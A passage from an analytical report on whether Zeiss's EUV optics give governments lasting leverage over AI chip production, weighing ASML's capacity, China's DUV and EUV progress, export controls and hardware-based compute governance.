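The evidence on past disruptions comes from other industries. Barrot and Sauvagnat, whom Akimitsu cites, found that natural disasters at suppliers caused large losses for their customers, concentrated where the input was specialised and hard to replace. Carvalho and colleagues found that disruption from the 2011 earthquake in Japan spread to both the suppliers and the customers of affected firms, and that it had a sizeable effect on the whole economy. Zeiss makes its mirrors for one customer's machines, so they seem to be an extreme case of the specialised inputs whose loss did the most damage in Barrot and Sauvagnat's study.

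There is less evidence about ASML itself. ASML says cyberattacks and materials shortages have disrupted some of its suppliers, but it doesn't name them or say how much production it lost.

Akimitsu recommends stockpiling minerals whose supply no one can rebuild quickly. A stockpile of EUV optics would be hard to justify now, because as long as Zeiss limits ASML's output, every set in a warehouse means one fewer scanner in a factory. It would make more sense once Zeiss had spare capacity.

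### How far ASML's money helps

ASML is already paying to prevent these problems. It owns a stake in Zeiss SMT, and at the end of 2025 it also had €1.91 billion in outstanding loans to the company and had made €1.19 billion in advance payments, according to Tom's Hardware. Since May 2025 the loans for capital spending have carried no interest, and the repayments vary with Zeiss SMT's revenue. ASML therefore bears part of the cost if Zeiss expands and the expected orders don't arrive.

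Zeiss needs ASML just as much. ASML's purchases from Zeiss in 2025 equaled nearly nine-tenths of Zeiss SMT's revenue of about €5.1 billion (the two companies' financial years differ by three months). ZEISS (2026) acknowledges in its half-year results that the whole group depends strongly on the semiconductor business.

This makes it very unlikely that Zeiss would abandon ASML or neglect its orders. It offers much less protection against a fire, and it can't speed up polishing, which takes months.

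A shared interest also doesn't guarantee that Zeiss and ASML will build enough capacity. Both would lose money on idle factories after a downturn, and ASML warns investors about overcapacity as well as shortages. AI companies would gain most from a large amount of spare capacity, but they wouldn't pay for it if it sat idle.

### What might limit AI compute first

More mirrors would not produce more AI compute if something else were scarcer. Patel says the main bottleneck was advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory dies) a couple of years ago and electricity in 2025, and that in 2026 it has moved to memory, processor wafers and the factories that make them. He expects EUV scanners to become the limit by 2028 or 2029, because their supply chain takes the longest to expand. A data centre can take less than a year to build, while a chip factory takes two or three.

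In *Scarcity of the EUV Lithography Machine, Infinite Demand*, Kearl, of the energy-data firm Enverus, already calls ASML's deliveries the primary constraint on AI compute. But Kearl describes each scanner as a multi-billion-dollar machine, while Patel puts the price at $300 million to $400 million. Patel's ranking deserves more weight because he gives his reasons and numbers.

Akimitsu is more worried about electricity. A typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection, and Akimitsu thinks power is becoming the constraint that determines who can build data centres. Patel thinks power is much simpler to expand than chipmaking.

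Chipmakers may also choose to grow slowly. Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* quotes Elon Musk complaining that Samsung, TSMC and Micron are not comfortable expanding as fast as he would like. The magazine adds that ASML could become the bottleneck after all if Musk builds the large chip factory he has planned.

Patel's own figures leave a good deal of room before scanners run short. He expects about 700 EUV scanners to be in use by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants 52 gigawatts a year. Scanners would run short only if several companies carried out plans of that size, though Musk alone has talked of 100 gigawatts. Patel also leaves out improvements in scanner speed. ASML's latest standard model exposes 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor, so each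 new set of optics supports more chips.

Memory is not a fully independent limit, because the most advanced memory chips also need EUV. Nearly half of the 2 million exposures in Patel's estimate for a gigawatt go to memory and supporting chips, and heise online reported in April 2026 that memory makers were providing half of ASML's revenue. To relieve the memory shortage, they will need more scanners and therefore more optics from Zeiss. An electricity shortage, by contrast, would make a delay at Oberkochen matter less, because companies that cannot power more data centres have less use for extra chips.

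## The case that the leverage is limited

Zeiss's mirrors are extremely hard to replace, but a sceptic can still doubt that withholding them would achieve much, even setting aside the legal obstacles and the Dutch government's existing controls on finished scanners. Chipmakers would keep the scanners they have. China can make fairly advanced chips without EUV and is developing its own EUV scanner, and foreign pressure may make it work harder.

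### Existing scanners keep running

Halting optics deliveries would only stop the number of scanners from growing, so the effect would build up slowly. Suppose chipmakers have 300 EUV scanners and plan to add 50 a year. If deliveries stop, they will have 300 after one year instead of 350, or 14 percent fewer. After three years they will have 300 instead of 450, or 33 percent fewer.

The real additions are larger. ASML (2026) plans about 65 standard scanners this year, and its planned increases would bring that to about 85 in 2027 and perhaps 110 in 2028. The starting figure of 300 for the end of 2025 is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since Zeiss says it has delivered more than 300 sets of optics. The table's last two rows are based on the assumptions that new scanners stop arriving at the end of 2026 and that ASML would otherwise have made 110 a year from 2028.

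| | Scanners if deliveries stop | Scanners if they continue | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers, after one year | 300 | 350 | 14% |
| Round numbers, after three years | 300 | 450 | 33% |
| ASML's plans, after one year | 365 | 450 | 19% |
| ASML's plans, after three years | 365 | 670 | 46% |

A count of machines probably understates the lost capacity, because new scanners are faster than existing ones. If the existing scanners averaged 160 wafers an hour and the new ones ran at 230, capacity would be 25 percent below plan after one year.

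Even so, AI companies might not feel a shortage for a long time, because they could take capacity from other users. By Patel's estimates, the 365 scanners could support more than 100 gigawatts of new AI capacity a year if they made only AI chips, about twice what Sam Altman wants for OpenAI. Phone and laptop makers wouldn't give up their whole share, but AI companies could probably outbid them for much of it.

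Advocates can reply that scanners need servicing, so a government could also stop repairs, spare parts and upgrades. ASML made €8.2 billion in sales from servicing and upgrading installed machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. In the third quarter of 2026, this work made up €3.3 billion of the company's €11.7 billion in sales. In ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), finance chief Roger Dassen attributes the unexpectedly high figure mainly to upgrades. Without ASML's help, chipmakers would lose the speed gains from upgrades and eventually the use of some machines.

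How quickly China would lose the use of its machines is much less certain. Khan called the possibility that China would fail to repair its imported equipment speculative, and thought the machines could take years to fall into disrepair. ASML also has most of this leverage because it services the machines, and Zeiss is needed only when a repair requires new optics.

The objection about speed is strongest against a plan to slow AI chip production everywhere. It is weak against a plan to deny EUV to China, which has no ASML EUV scanners to keep running, though it does have a large stock of immersion DUV scanners.

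### Making advanced chips without EUV

According to Tom's Hardware, one exposure on a DUV scanner resolves features of about 30 nanometres, compared with 13 for standard EUV. To print a denser layer, a factory uses multi-patterning, which splits the pattern across several masks with widely spaced lines and prints each set of lines between the others. Every extra pass takes scanner time and must align with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. Defects also accumulate. If each extra pass ruined 1 percent of the chips, 40 extra passes would ruin about a third of them (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

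Sohail (2026) reports in *EUV Machinery To Remain Paramount For China’s Commercial Chip Rise* that Rohmund, the head of Zeiss SMT, thinks relying on DUV lithography will limit China's commercial production to 7-nanometre chips. TSMC is moving to 2 nanometres. (These names label generations of chips and no longer refer to the size of any particular feature.) Rohmund says DUV can also produce 5-nanometre-class chips, but with low yields and at a cost that only large state subsidies could sustain. China already subsidises its chip industry heavily, so that cost may not be much of a barrier.

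The best Chinese example in 2026 is Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC makes without EUV on its N+3 process. Sohail considers the process competitive with N6, an older TSMC process that uses EUV. The processor itself is much less competitive, since Apple's low-power cores outperform the Kirin's fastest cores by a considerable margin while using about one watt.

An AI developer can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it can get the chips and the electricity. China has so far used DUV to make respectable chips, but not enough of them to do this at the scale of US companies. IAPS estimates that those companies' AI chip output is 50 to 100 times China's.

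Chipmakers without EUV scanners, which use Zeiss's mirrors, can use DUV scanners instead, but Zeiss also makes the optics for ASML's DUV machines. In Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, a supply chain executive says most Chinese production lines still use ASML or Nikon machines. ASML (2026) expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners, a type of DUV machine, this year. Zeiss has no monopoly on the optics for these scanners, because Nikon makes them too. Germany and the Netherlands would therefore need Japan's cooperation to cut off China's supply, whereas the Dutch government can block EUV sales on its own.

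China has also begun making its own immersion scanners. Li described the programme in July 2026 as moving towards limited commercial use, in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. The Shanghai company Aishengna had delivered its first five machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). To make 7-nanometre chips, a scanner must align successive exposures much more precisely than it does for 28-nanometre chips. In 2021 Khan expected an earlier immersion design from the Chinese company SMEE to process less than a third as many wafers as the leading machines.

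The Financial Times reported in September that the flagship Chinese immersion scanner, which SMIC and Huawei are testing, uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Stanciuc (2026) relays the report in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* and adds that Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If both are true, the lenses probably came from second-hand machines or through intermediaries.

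Zeiss optics reached a Chinese scanner maker despite the company's exclusive arrangement with ASML, which supports the case that the leverage is limited. But the use of second-hand lenses also suggests that, after decades of work, Chinese firms still couldn't make good enough lenses for DUV, which are considerably easier to make than EUV mirrors. A scanner that depends on old lenses is also hard to produce in quantity, because their supply is limited.

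Other ways around EUV look less promising for AI chips. Nanoimprint lithography presses a pattern into the wafer with a mould, so it needs no projection optics. *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* (Liu, 2026) notes doubts about the technique's volumes and yields, and about its use for anything other than optical chips. Electron beams can draw very fine features but are too slow for mass production. Advanced packaging helps more. In *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check* (Kuo, 2026), Zeiss concedes that packaging improves overall performance but says it can't fully replace EUV.

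### China's own EUV scanner

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) gives the most detailed account of China's EUV work. A team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but by December it had not produced a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Köhler's *Ist die Stellung von Zeiss auf dem Weltmarkt durch China gefährdet?* (September 2026) still reported no working chip from the prototype, though its description relies on the Reuters report.

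Reuters's sources said the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers have struggled to obtain optics like Zeiss's. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics made the prototype operational by getting EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need significant refinement. The institute has advertised uncapped salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates. The struggle to obtain optics is good evidence that the mirrors are a chokepoint, since it comes from people trying to get past it.

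The team has also taken parts from older ASML machines and used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Salvage can get a prototype working, but series production would require someone in China to make every part repeatedly to the same standard.

The light source has a long way to go as well. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented one with an output of 15 watts and said that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML needed 250 watts to expose 125 wafers an hour. If speed simply scaled with power, 15 watts would allow

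125 × 15 / 250 = 7.5 wafers an hour

and that assumes mirrors as good as Zeiss's. With eleven mirrors of 65 percent reflectivity instead of 70, it would be about three.

Such a machine would be useless to TSMC, but a government might still want it. At 7.5 wafers an hour, running half the time, it would make about 33,000 exposures a year. If each wafer needs 20 exposures and holds 60 large dies, that is roughly 100,000 dies a year before defects. A few such machines could supply a military programme but not a commercial AI industry.

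This difference between a working machine and a competitive one explains much of the disagreement among forecasts. In 2021 Khan estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV scanners and might never succeed. The 2028 and 2030 dates refer only to working chips from the prototype. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), South Korean specialists doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless.

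The longest forecast is about 15 years, and news reports attribute it to Rohmund. Kwon (2026), in *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과*, reports that he was speaking to Bloomberg TV at a trade fair in Taiwan. Rohmund was responding to a 15-year forecast, which he called a reasonable estimate, and he said it was hard to judge how fast China was progressing. heise online (2026) turned this into a headline stating that China is 15 years away.

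Zeiss has a commercial interest in that answer. A long lead reassures ASML's customers and investors, and it supports Rohmund's view that the United States does not need to tighten controls on DUV. ASML has similar interests. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* reports that its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has said the EUV ban will leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. The Korean specialists have less at stake and reach a broadly similar conclusion.

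ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV followed 18 years later, in 2019. At the same pace, the Shenzhen prototype would lead to commercial chips in 2043. China should be quicker because it has hired people who helped build ASML's machines, but ASML had Zeiss to make its mirrors. Commercial production in the second half of the 2030s seems plausible, but nobody outside the project knows how good the Changchun mirrors are, and their quality could move the date by years in either direction.

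### Indigenisation and retaliation

Rohmund also told Bloomberg that extending controls on DUV would do no good and would only speed up Chinese innovation. If he is right, this is a serious drawback, because each new restriction would push China to replace foreign inputs with its own sooner, shortening the period in which the restrictions work.

*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, disputes the claim that export controls drive China to build its own chipmaking equipment. China published a roadmap in September 2015 that called for domestic production of immersion DUV scanners before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030, and the modern US chip controls didn't begin until April 2018. China also came to dominate solar cells without any US controls on the equipment, so a lack of restrictions doesn't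 guarantee that a country stays dependent. Research spending by Chinese equipment makers grew very quickly both before and after the controls began, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

CSIS accepts that the controls increased China's desire for its own equipment. The memory-chip maker YMTC began replacing American suppliers in 2019, with more than 800 people working on it full time. No significant US controls applied to the company then, but it feared future ones. CSIS argues that greater desire didn't necessarily mean faster progress, because the later controls also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts and expertise.

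CSIS's spending figures may not reflect a further mechanism. A new scanner improves when factories use it and report problems, but no factory wants an unproven machine when it can buy one from ASML. Stanciuc describes how Huawei now invests in Chinese lithography suppliers and helps get their machines into factories. Controls make this easier by removing the better alternative.

For EUV, the timing fits the sceptics' account fairly well. China's recruitment drive for chip experts abroad began in 2019, according to Reuters, the same year the Dutch government cancelled SMIC's EUV licence. But even if the ban brought a Chinese EUV scanner forward from, say, 2045 to 2038, China would still have spent almost two decades without machines it could otherwise have bought. The argument that controls backfire is more convincing for immersion DUV, where a Chinese replacement is already in testing and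 a ban might gain only a few years.

China might also retaliate. Khan expected it to consider restricting exports of raw materials such as rare earths and gallium, and to penalise foreign firms. He thought buyers would eventually find other sources. After China briefly curbed rare earth exports in 2010, its share of world rare earth mining fell from 97 percent to 71 percent by 2018. But that decline took eight years, which is a long time for a factory to wait, and China still processed virtually all of the mined material. When Khan wrote, China had not substantially restricted exports in response to chip controls, but it now restricts exports of some minerals.

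The direct commercial cost also depends on which machines a government controls. Keeping the EUV ban costs ASML no existing sales in China, but restricting DUV machines could. Dassen said in April 2026 that ASML expected 20 percent of its sales to go to China this year, and that the MATCH Act's restrictions could push total sales towards the low end of its forecast. He added that other customers could absorb some of the demand, according to a news story on SemiWiki. Chipmakers elsewhere are short of machines, so losing Chinese orders would cost ASML less now than it usually would.

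### How long concentration lasts

Whether the leverage lasts long enough depends partly on when the mechanisms that rely on it will be ready. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assesses 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and argues that all of them depend on a few firms making the advanced chips. Governments can already restrict equipment, but the mechanisms an international treaty would most need, such as meters on AI chips that count their computations, don't yet exist in usable form. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment.

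Work that began in 2026 would therefore finish between about 2031 and 2034, before most forecast dates for commercial Chinese EUV but after the dates given for working chips from the prototype. Any delay would leave little margin, and chip companies have little reason to start without a government requirement. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by accelerating a rival's innovation, while very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. The model cannot show where the current controls fall between those extremes.

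Control of Zeiss's optics could still be valuable even if the advantage is temporary. If it delays a rival source of chips until 2038, governments have time to build meters and agree on rules for using them, though the delay achieves much less if they don't use that time.

### What would settle the argument

Several developments over the next few years would help to decide between the two sides:

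- The Shenzhen prototype might print a working chip by 2028. The source of its mirrors would matter more than the date. Mirrors from Changchun would suggest that the main barrier is falling, while salvaged or smuggled ones would show that controls leak and that China still can't make its own.
- A Chinese immersion scanner with Chinese lenses might enter mass production. This would be an early sign, because a firm that can't yet make DUV lenses reliably is unlikely to make EUV mirrors reliably.
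- SMIC might raise its yields on 5-nanometre-class chips. If China's AI chip output reached, say, a fifth of US companies' output without EUV, the mirrors would matter much less than advocates think.
- The United States and its allies might withdraw servicing from immersion scanners in China. If Chinese factories kept up their output for two or three years afterwards, the reply about spare parts would look weak.
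- Congress might pass the MATCH Act. China's response would show how far it is willing to go with minerals, and orders for Chinese scanners would show whether tighter controls create customers for them.
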